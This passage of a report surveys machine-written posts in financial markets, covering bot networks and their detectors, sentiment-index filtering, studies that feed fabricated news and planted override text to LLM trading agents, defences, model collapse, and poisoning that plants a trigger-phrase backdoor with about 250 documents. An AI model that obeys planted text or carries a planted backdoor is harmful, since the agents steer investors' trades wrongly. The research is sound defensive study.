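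Some accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which copied articles from established publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Following those links led to 1,140 accounts, most of which promoted cryptocurrency. One account had posted a refusal to give investment advice or predict share prices.

The accounts looked quite ordinary individually. They had 74 followers on average, many were more than seven years old, and they mixed original tweets, replies and retweets. Many used stolen selfies. Botometer, which combines more than 1,000 features of an account into a bot score, rated nearly all of them as human. However, they were unusually connected to each other. Each followed about 13 of the others, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts in a comparison group.

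Yang and Menczer also tried to detect such accounts from their text, using the detector OpenAI offered at the time. They averaged the scores of each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the network from 1,140 human accounts. At that threshold, the detector flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Some had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave "thank you" and "amen" high scores.

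The search could find only networks whose owners carelessly published a chatbot's refusals. It shows that such networks existed within months of ChatGPT's release, but not how common they were. Yang and Menczer did not study whether the network affected cryptocurrency prices.

### How much varied wording hides

To test a detector fairly, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, and on real platforms they rarely do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore added invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram about the 2025 conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then had a language model write posts for 5 to 20 fictional channels, which mixed ordinary news comments with a shared invented story, and kept all of these posts offline.

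The table gives each detection method's score. A score of 1 means that the method rated every campaign channel as more suspicious than every real one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Campaign shares this clue | Campaign does not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting within two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Identical links | 1.00 | about 0.5 |

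Each method fails completely when the clue it relies on is missing. Another detector compares the meaning of posts. It converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar content get similar lists, even in different languages. It found every campaign that posted its story four times a day per channel, regardless of how the wording varied.

Campaigns that posted once a day were much harder to find. The scores were still high, at 0.87 to 0.94, but the ten most suspicious channels included at most one campaign channel on average. For the hardest campaign, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of its channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 real ones, an investigator would catch eight and wrongly flag about 32.

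The detector wrongly flagged about 30% of the channels that mostly relay news from the same agencies, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels. Detectors would probably make similar mistakes on stock boards after an earnings announcement, when many honest people repeat the same few facts. The experiment covered war news and channels that broadcast to subscribers, so its exact error rates won't carry over to investors' posts.

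### Why test scores look better than they should

Some detectors have nearly perfect reported accuracy. *TRACE-Bot*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), combines an account's profile, its sequence of posts, replies and reposts, and the scores of two text detectors. It correctly classified 98.46% of 456 test accounts from the dataset that Yang and Menczer built from their crypto network and 1,140 human accounts. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 people and missed 3 of the 228 bots.

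Wang and colleagues split the accounts at random, with 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. All the bots came from one network, so the program was trained on hundreds of accounts with the same owner as the bots in the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the program would detect bots from a network with a different owner. Training on one network and testing on another would be a harder and more useful test.

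The profile data alone did as well as the complete system, which suggests that the system relied on a shortcut. The bots' profiles often mentioned cryptocurrency, while the human accounts came from older collections made for other purposes. A program could score well by learning to label crypto enthusiasts as bots, and it would then delete many real investors from a sentiment index.

Half of the accounts in the test were bots, which also makes the detector's flags look more reliable than they would be on a platform with fewer bots. If only 2% of accounts on a platform were bots and the error rates stayed the same, 47% of the accounts the detector flagged would belong to people.

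BotSim, a simulated network of accounts run by language models, provides a second dataset. Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that BotSim's creators found that detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy on these accounts. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 other detectors or variants on both datasets, and 12 did worse on the simulated bots, with one falling from 96% to 63%.

However, the simulated accounts become easy to recognise once a program can train on them. TRACE-Bot reached 97.5%, and 99% with profile data alone. All the simulated accounts come from one piece of software, so a program can learn the patterns that software produces instead of anything real bots have in common. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured such patterns when they built a simulated copy of their Telegram channels. A simple program could tell simulated posts from real ones with a score of 0.96.

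Their simulation also made campaigns harder to find, because the ordinary simulated channels were too similar to each other. The typical channel's similarity score was about 40 times as high as in the real data, and the performance of the detector that compares meaning fell to about 0.6. They warn that the same could happen on real platforms as more people write with language models. A campaign would then stand out less even if its own posts stayed the same.

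For *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) collected 283,017 messages from 39 Telegram groups that openly organise cryptocurrency pump-and-dump schemes, and found 2,246 pump announcements. Their program reads each message together with the five before it and the five after it, so neighbouring examples share up to ten messages. A random split would be misleading because it would put the same messages in both the training and test data. To avoid this, they trained on the earliest 60% of the data and tested on the latest 20%.

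The simpler of their two main programs caught 88% of the announcements, and 71% of its alarms were correct. The more complex one caught 78%, and 89% of its alarms were correct. These figures are lower than TRACE-Bot's but easier to believe. The organisers made the task easy by using stock phrases such as "minutes left", which appeared in 41% of the examples with an announcement and 2% of the others.

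The data end in 2023 and cover only groups known for pumps, and these groups announce their intentions to members. The program would raise many more false alarms in ordinary chat, where announcements are much rarer. It also wouldn't recognise a campaign disguised as independent opinion, the kind that distorts a sentiment index.

The method used to identify coins in posts matters for anyone building an index. A rule that looked for the first known ticker in the text identified none of the 420 coins in the test, partly because some tickers, such as FOR and AT, are also common words. Language models identified 92% to 96% of the coins.

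Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, joined posts with market data in a daily risk score for each stock:

risk = 0.25 × post volume + 0.15 × positive tone + 0.20 × bot activity + 0.20 × similar wording + 0.20 × unusual trading

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and a total of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The formula can't easily separate manipulation from real excitement. For example, when a company announces an exciting product, the five parts might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. The total is 0.585, which counts as high risk even though there are few bots and little repeated wording.

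The evaluation is also very small, with 33 labelled combinations of stock and day, of which three were manipulation. A detector that catches only half of all cases would catch all three one time in eight. Neela reports that the system flagged GameStop 22 days before its January 2021 peak. But old Reddit data were unavailable, so Neela generated artificial Reddit figures to match published descriptions of such episodes. The warning therefore partly reflects hindsight about GameStop. Combining posts with trading data is still sensible, and regulators could test it with real account records.

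### Mass suspensions on X

Recent evidence from X suggests that much automated posting is still crude. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied posts that X had labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. They found 734,173 accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese and mostly repeated wording that several other accounts used. Together these accounts published about 495 million posts.

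About 30% of the posts carried no recognisable message, 24% were about everyday topics such as the weather, and 23% asked for money or offered ways to earn it. Political claims made up 0.04%. The posts mostly did not reach outsiders. In the large discussions that the researchers could trace, most reactions came from other accounts in the same population.

X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The 96.8% rate is much higher than the 37% in Cresci and colleagues' study, but the two groups of accounts are too different to conclude from this that enforcement has improved. Accounts that repeat the same text are the easiest to find.

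The suspensions did not keep the posts off the platform. The accounts published about 670 posts each on average, and half were active for less than two days, either because X stopped them quickly or because their owners abandoned them. The owners also opened accounts in bulk, a median of 8.9 seconds apart, so losing one probably mattered little to them.

Identity checks would make it harder to run many accounts, while posting limits would reduce what each account can do. Cookson and colleagues' StockTwits sample averages 132 posts a day per stock. If a stock drew that many posts from other accounts, an account limited to ten posts a day could write at most about 7% of the total. A label for automated accounts would help index builders only if owners declared the automation or the platform could detect it.

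Payment rules may matter as well. Posting by these accounts jumped in November 2024, within days of X's switch from sharing advertising revenue with users to paying them based on engagement from paying subscribers. Their posts mentioned the payment scheme about seven times as often as those of other Chinese-language accounts. But posting by other Chinese-language accounts also rose about sevenfold on the day of the jump, so a change in how X labelled languages could explain part of it. Ichikawa and colleagues call their findings about the payment rules tentative.

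The researchers found only accounts that repeat themselves, so their results don't cover campaigns that vary their wording. Both kinds could easily exist at once, with the repetitive accounts producing most of the posts and accounting for most of the suspensions.

Account suspensions can also mislead researchers. Cresci and colleagues noted that Twitter's data service returned an error for a suspended account instead of its details. Someone who collects old posts today may therefore get fewer bot posts than traders saw at the time. A sentiment index tested on that data would look more accurate than it was in live use.

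### What filtering does to an index

The bullishness formula illustrates the benefits and drawbacks. In the earlier example, people write 30 buy posts and 10 sell posts on a board, and a campaign adds 60 buy posts.

| Posts in the index | Buy | Sell | Bullishness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 30 | 10 | 1.04 |
| People and campaign, no filter | 90 | 10 | 2.11 |
| Filter removes 90% of campaign posts and 10% of people's posts | 33 | 9 | 1.22 |
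| No campaign, filter removes 10% of people's posts | 27 | 9 | 1.03 |
| No campaign, filter removes a third of people's buy posts | 20 | 10 | 0.65 |

The filter removes most of the error, and it adds almost none on a quiet day if its mistakes fall evenly on buyers and sellers. In the last row, the mistakes are uneven. Enthusiasts who repeat slogans look like a coordinated campaign, so a filter based on common wording may delete mostly optimists' posts. The bias would also change from day to day, because people probably repeat slogans most when they are most excited.

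Deleting real users has a second cost, because an average of fewer posts is noisier. Suppose individual posts vary five times as much as the board's overall mood does from day to day, and the average tone of machine posts varies as much as that mood. The share of the index's variation that reflects people's mood is then

(1 − φ)² / [(1 − φ)²(1 + 25/n) + φ²]

where φ is the machine share and n is the number of human posts. The table compares an unfiltered index with one whose filter removes 90% of machine posts and 41% of human posts, the share of random accounts that the 2023 text detector flagged. Each percentage is the predictive content left, relative to a board with no machine posts and no filter.

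| Human posts per day | Machine share | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 10% | 99% | 90% |
| 132 | 50% | 54% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | over 99% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 66% |

On the busy board, the filter is worth using when machines write half of the posts but not when they write a tenth. On the quiet board, it does more harm than good in both cases. A better filter that removes only 5% of human posts changes this. When machines write half of the posts, the index then keeps 98% of its predictive content on the busy board and 96% on the quiet one. Before deleting anything, a researcher should estimate how many real users the filter removes, for example by running it on posts from before 2022.

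Some rules limit the damage from bots without identifying them. Kim and Kim count only each person's latest message in a period, so an account that posts 500 times has the same weight as one that posts once. This does nothing against a campaign with 500 accounts, but it doesn't exclude any account.

Removing the busiest accounts altogether as suspected bots is riskier, because it could also delete the few informed posters. In the University of Iowa's study of Yahoo, the small ability to predict prices came almost entirely from the heaviest posters.

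## Tests of AI systems that read or learn from this text

Machine-written posts can affect trading without passing through a sentiment index, because investors can now use trading agents, which are programs built around a language model that can gather information, including these posts, and choose trades on their own. In 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their brokerage accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed with similar services.

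False text can harm AI systems in two ways. An agent may read it while making a decision, in which case the harm mostly ends when the text disappears. Or a developer may train a new model on it, and the errors can then affect decisions about stocks the text never mentioned. Researchers have directly tested what happens when agents read false text, but only with historical data or simulations. The main experiments on training concern general language models, so applying their results to market sentiment requires some inference.

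### One false report in the feed

IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how a slightly altered repost could fool stock-prediction models that predate today's agents. The largest recent test, Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), recorded about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks.

Their main agent was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. It took in prices, technical indicators and news, and output a decision to buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers recorded its output on ordinary news, then added one fabricated item and ran the agent again. They counted the attack as successful if the decision or the number of shares changed.

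Attacks using fabricated information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a cruder attack that planted text telling the model to abandon its instructions. A false report fits the agent's instructions to act on news, unlike a command to ignore them. When the researchers reran the agent with nothing added, none of 150 decisions changed, so random variation in its answers does not explain the result.

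Claims about one dramatic event worked most often, at 79% of the time, while text that only described a positive or negative mood worked 51% of the time. In a separate set of tests based on real types of market news, false regulatory reports changed 67% of decisions and general market narratives changed 26%. Across that set, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the false item was meant to push them, compared with 52% for the narratives.

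In Wang and Saxena's tests, a single false report changed the AI system's decision in all 60 trials, even with up to 240 other headlines in the feed. By contrast, if a sentiment index scored each of those 241 items between −1 and +1 and averaged them, one extremely negative item would lower the result by only about 0.004. However, the other headlines were artificial news about the wider economy, and none contradicted the false report. A prompt denial from the company might have reduced its effect.

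### A feed full of fake posts

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of flooding in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*. They varied the share of fake posts among the social media posts that a trading system read. Their standard system used GPT-4o-mini in several roles. Three analysts covered social media, news and company finances, and a coordinator combined their reports before a risk check and a trade. The fake posts either had a random tone or were always strongly negative.

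The table gives the change in the system's return over one month of trading Apple shares, in percentage points compared with a run without fake posts. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Fake share of posts read | Random tone, standard system | Negative, standard system | Negative, one model doing everything | Negative, separate bull and bear coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | +2.0 | −0.6 | −5.2 | −0.5 |
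| 30% | +0.9 | −3.2 | −5.6 | −0.6 |
| 45% | +2.3 | −3.6 | −5.7 | −0.1 |
| 60% | +1.6 | −4.3 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +1.7 | −4.4 | −5.4 | −1.3 |

Posts with a random tone did no harm, as expected if unrelated quirks cancel out. Negative posts began to seriously damage the standard system somewhere between 15% and 30%. The pattern was similar when Sua and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model.

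Only the one-sided campaign lost these agents money, because they read each day's posts as new evidence. A researcher using an index, by contrast, can correct for a steady one-sided tone.

The test covers only Apple stock in November 2021, when its price rose by roughly a tenth. An agent that did not hold Apple because of negative posts missed that rise, but the same posts might have helped it in a falling month. The researchers make a similar point about long bear markets. The percentages are shares of the posts the system selected to read, not of all posts on the platform. If a system reads only the ten most prominent posts, three fake ones make up 30% of its reading, even if the platform has thousands more.

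### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed trading decision does not necessarily lose much money. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured the cost of tampering with one stock's headlines on one day. Their system traded ten large American stocks over 14 months, using a price forecast and a language model's score for each headline. Without tampering, it earned 19.2%.

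They altered headlines in ways a human reader would not notice, and repeated the simulation for each stock and day with news. One kind of alteration reduced the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and another by 3.18 points. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports the 3.67 points as a loss of annual return, but the original calculation covers the whole 14 months.

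The effects varied widely around the average. Altering Tesla headlines on February 28, 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points, while altering Nvidia headlines the next day raised it by 4.6. One changed trade affects how much money the system has to invest from then on, so much of the eventual gain or loss depends on what the market did later. Hidden alterations are also a different problem from flooding, since a program could catch them by comparing the text it received with the text visible on the page.

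The same survey reports that 69% of the false items in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached the agent's decision. The original paper instead reports that 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false, which is a different quantity. If an attacker planted 1,000 false items and an agent retrieved ten items, seven of them false, 70% of the retrieved items would be false, but only 0.7% of the planted items would have reached the agent.

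Liu and colleagues tested an attack on an agent trading Bitcoin over 60 days in spring 2023. The attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%). It also altered the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post online could not do. Without that part, the attack changed 14 decisions. The agent returned 22.3% under the full attack and 23.5% without it. Three other attack methods changed decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%.

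Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, studied five assets, including Bitcoin and Nvidia, in the first quarter of 2026. When 10% of the news items were fabricated, about 20% of the agent's decisions that could be steered went the attacker's way. For attacks that pushed the agent to buy, the rate rose from 19% to 28% when 40% of the items were fabricated, and to 31% when 80% were. The typical successful attack changed the portfolio's final value by $0, because the agent often already held the position that the new decision required.

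Persistent attacks did more damage. In one design, three analysts voted on each trade, and without an attack the system beat holding the assets by 12.3 percentage points. Fabricated news pushing it to buy cut that lead to 0.3 points. In a design where a single model made the final decision, the lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4.

Wang and Saxena also ran persistent campaigns on accounts with $10,000 in equity and $10,000 borrowed. The accounts gained $1,309 on average when the campaign pushed the agent to buy, mostly because one stock rose sharply, and lost $309 when it pushed the agent to sell. The attacker controlled whether the agent bought or sold, but whether those trades made money depended on the market. To profit, the attacker would need a position of their own, as the Sichuan investor had in soda ash futures.

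The more serious risk may be that many agents react alike. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within three minutes. If thousands of agents read the same feed through the same few models, their mistakes will not average out. Nobody knows how many agents do this, and Wang and Saxena did not estimate how many it would take to move a price.

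### How many decisions would change anyway

Some of these success rates probably include decisions that any extra article would have changed. Unusually, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured this in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They built three forecasting systems on small open models and gave them 500 questions from prediction sites, such as whether an event would happen by a given date. Each system searched 17.4 million news articles, kept the most relevant, and estimated a probability.

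Lu and Zhang counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 50% in the attacker's direction. With one system, a single fake article per question flipped 56% of the forecasts that could flip, and ten flipped 89%. But 12% flipped when they just reran the system with different random choices, and five balanced articles on the topic flipped between 17% and 32%, depending on the system and direction. Five fake articles pushing the first system towards yes flipped 74%, 44 points more than the balanced articles did.

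The systems also forecast poorly even without fake articles. Lu and Zhang used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The best system that read the news scored 0.184, and fake articles worsened this to 0.372. Since 15% of the events happened, forecasting 15% for every question would have scored 0.127. The market prices scored 0.074. A system this weak may be easier to mislead than one a careful firm would use.

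Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they did not test how much adding a block of text, regardless of its content, would affect the decision. One of their results, from a single false report about one stock, suggests that the added text isn't the whole explanation. The report always changed the decision until they removed details that made it sound credible. After that it never did, although the claim itself remained.

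### Which defences held up

Wang and Saxena also use that comparison to argue against filtering news by its content alone. Genuine breaking news has the same signs of credibility as the false report, so a filter that blocks reports with those signs would keep the agent from learning about real events. A true report and a false one can even have identical wording. They did not run a filter to test this argument.

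Lu and Zhang tested three defences, one of which removed articles whose wording was unusually predictable, a clue that statistical AI detectors also use. The table shows how often fake articles still flipped a forecast.

| Defence | Fake articles | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | One | 56% |
| None | Five | 74% |
| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Five, from obscure publishers | 14% |
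| Accept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Five, with an accepted publisher's name | 77% |
| Forecast separately from each article, then take the median | One | 18% |
| Forecast separately from each article, then take the median | Five | 52% |
| Remove articles with very predictable wording | Five, with more varied wording | 67% |

The wording filter caught every fake article that the model wrote with default settings, but it also wrongly removed 5% of real news. After a small change to how the model generated text, the filter caught only 31% of the fake articles. The list of accepted publishers worked until a fake article carried a listed publisher's name, so a system must verify where each article came from instead of relying on its label. Message board posts often have no publisher, so the nearest equivalent is to check the identity of the accounts.

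Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median worked while fake articles were a minority. When five of about seven forecasts came from fakes, the median was usually one of those five. Choosing articles more strictly made the problem worse, because the fakes were written for the question and looked more relevant than real news. One system kept up to ten articles, of which 4.1 were fake on average, while a stricter one kept up to five, of which 3.7 were fake.

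A system can limit the effect of volume by counting stories instead of articles. The system in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges related coverage into a summary before scoring it, so repetition does not give a story extra weight. The Sichuan investor's 13 articles about an earthquake would probably count as one story. Merging does not protect against a single false report, which was enough to mislead Wang and Saxena's agent.

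More capable models did only somewhat better. On a smaller set of attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65% of the time, compared with 44% for the larger GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025. In most tests, Wang and Saxena labelled the added item as adversarial, which affected some models far more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the item was labelled, but did so in 46% of trials when the item appeared as an ordinary headline. Labelling the attacks in a safety test can therefore make a cautious model look immune. None of the tests covers the strongest models available in late 2026.

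Using several models helped if they checked the news against other evidence. In one of Wang and Saxena's designs, three analysts reported to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. The attack succeeded 9% of the time against this design, compared with 75% against a single agent. When the analysts debated one another instead, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, because the debate turned one false story into an apparent consensus that the trader acted on.

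Voting helped in some cases. Na and colleagues tested a system of three voting analysts, each built on models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, by giving one analyst fabricated news. Attempts to make the system sell almost never worked, but 44% of attempts to make it buy did. On about 45% of the days when a buy attack could change the outcome, another analyst already favoured buying, so the misled analyst's vote gave buying a majority. When two analysts were misled, 69% of the attacks succeeded.

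The most useful protection seems to be giving the agent data that posters can't write, such as past prices. When Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent prices and similar past periods, the attack changed 11 of 60 decisions, compared with 16 without the summary. A difference of five days is weak evidence on its own. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news pulled an adaptive agent's returns back towards the market benchmark, while a rule-bound agent's returns stayed stable. The rules limited how the second agent could act on the news, although false stories still influenced its decisions.

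Wang and Saxena suggest making such limits explicit by requiring stronger evidence for larger trades and capping how far a single unverified report can change a position. A cap works without identifying false news, so better-written fakes would not defeat it. It would also make the agent slower to act on real news, but they have not yet measured that effect.

### Training on machine-written text

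The decline of models that learn from other models' output became widely known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

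When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare kinds of posts disappear first. Suppose one post in 1,000 contains original research on a company, and a model reproduces the human mix of posts perfectly. A sample of 1,000 posts from that model has a 37% chance of containing no research posts (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If it contains none, a model trained only on that sample has no examples to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to produce research posts again.

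Errors also build up when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's posts. Suppose each model estimates the average tone of posts from n examples, and the tone of single posts has a variance of σ². The first model learns from human posts, and its estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. The second learns from posts centred on the first model's estimate and adds its own sampling error, which brings the total to 2σ²/n. After g generations, the error variance is gσ²/n.

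This calculation assumes that each generation throws away the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that in practice machine-written text accumulates alongside human text. In the same example, the second model would learn from n human posts and n machine-written ones. The new sampling error affects only half of its data, so it adds a quarter of σ²/n. The third model adds a ninth, and so on. The table gives the error variance as a multiple of σ²/n.

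| Generation | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.63 |

When the original data are kept, the total never exceeds about 1.65. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression, and keeping the original data also prevented model collapse in their experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

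The result is reassuring about random errors but not about a consistent bias. If machine-written posts are more bullish than human ones by an amount d and make up a share φ of the training data, the learned average is too high by φd, no matter how many posts the developer collects. In a related result, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

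Investors' slang changes quickly, which gives developers of sentiment models a reason to discard old data. A firm that retrains its model each year on only that year's posts comes close to the conditions in which errors build up. Keeping a dated archive of human posts from before November 2022 would be an inexpensive precaution, even if some of the slang in it is out of date.

### When a small number of documents is enough

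A tiny amount of training data can also do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on text that included a small number of documents designed to teach a hidden behaviour, producing nonsense after a certain trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

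The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as the training data grows, likely because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so extra clean documents don't contradict what the poisoned ones teach. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer.

The planted behaviour was simple, and the experiment does not show that 250 posts could make a model permanently bullish about Apple, since millions of other documents discuss Apple. An obscure company is a more plausible target. The median company on Yahoo drew 23 messages a month around 2000, so 250 planted posts would match almost a year of its discussion. The experiment tested trigger phrases, so it does not show whether those posts would change a model's general opinion of the company.

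Ordinary social media text can also damage a model without any attacker. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, further trained four language models on posts from X. In one version, the low-quality posts were short and very popular, and the comparison posts were longer and less popular. As the share of low-quality posts rose from 0% to 100%, the score on a reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. More training on good instructions repaired only part of the damage.

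The researchers chose posts by length, popularity or sensational style, regardless of whether a machine wrote them. Their result is therefore about what spreads on social media, which would include a catchphrase such as "to the moon" from a person or a machine. Labeling posts as positive or negative may take little reasoning, so the damage probably matters more for an agent that has to weigh conflicting reports.

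### Sentiment models that learn the wrong labels

These results suggest several problems for sentiment models, although the problems are inferred from general principles, not from tests on investor posts. A classifier trained on StockTwits users' bullish and bearish tags also learns from any false tags that bots or promoters add.

Random tagging mistakes do fairly little harm. If a post has probability p of being truly bullish and 10% of all tags are wrong at random, the probability that it is tagged bullish is 0.1 + 0.8p. This is above 50% exactly when p is, so with enough data the classifier still puts posts on the correct side of 50%.

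One-sided tagging mistakes are worse. Suppose 20% of truly bearish posts are tagged bullish and no truly bullish posts are tagged bearish. In a group of similar posts where a share p is truly bullish, the share tagged bullish is p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.8p. This exceeds 50% once p is above 37.5%, so a classifier trained on the tags can label a mostly bearish group as bullish. More training data with the same errors would not help.

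False tags can also change what a word means to the classifier. Suppose a Naive Bayes program is trained on 1,000 bullish and 1,000 bearish posts, and "dilution" (the drop in each existing share's stake when a company issues new shares) appears in 10 of the bullish posts and 50 of the bearish ones. Because the word is a fifth as common in bullish posts, it lowers the odds that a new post is bullish. If promotional software then adds 200 posts tagged bullish that all use the word to play down one company's dilution, it appears in 210 of 1,200 bullish posts, or 17.5%, against 5% of bearish ones. The word now multiplies the odds that a post is bullish by 3.5.

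The classifier would then score honest warnings about dilution at any other company as optimistic until someone retrained it. Deleting the promotional posts from the index would not fix this, because the error is in the classifier. Counting each account only once in the training data would help if the 200 posts came from a few accounts.

Labelling posts with a language model avoids relying on users' tags, but the model may resemble the one that wrote many of the posts and share its tendencies. In Balasubramaniam and colleagues' test, chatbot replies looked far more bullish relative to human ones when the same chatbot did the scoring than when an untuned version of the model did.

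Asking a second model to check the labels helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of posts, both are wrong on 1% when their errors are independent and on 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, more capable models agreed more with one another, which suggests that choosing the best two models might increase the overlap in their errors.

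Models with a fixed training date could help measure the effect of machine-written training text. Ren and colleagues describe ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT-Instruct, each a series of yearly models trained only on text published by that year. The series are meant to keep knowledge of the future out of tests on past prices, but a version ending in 2021 would also have seen hardly any chatbot text. A researcher could have that version and a 2026 version label the same recent posts, then ask people to label the posts on which they disagree. Some disagreements would come from new slang that the older model doesn't know. If the newer model were wrong more often than the older one on posts without such slang, contaminated training text would be a plausible reason.
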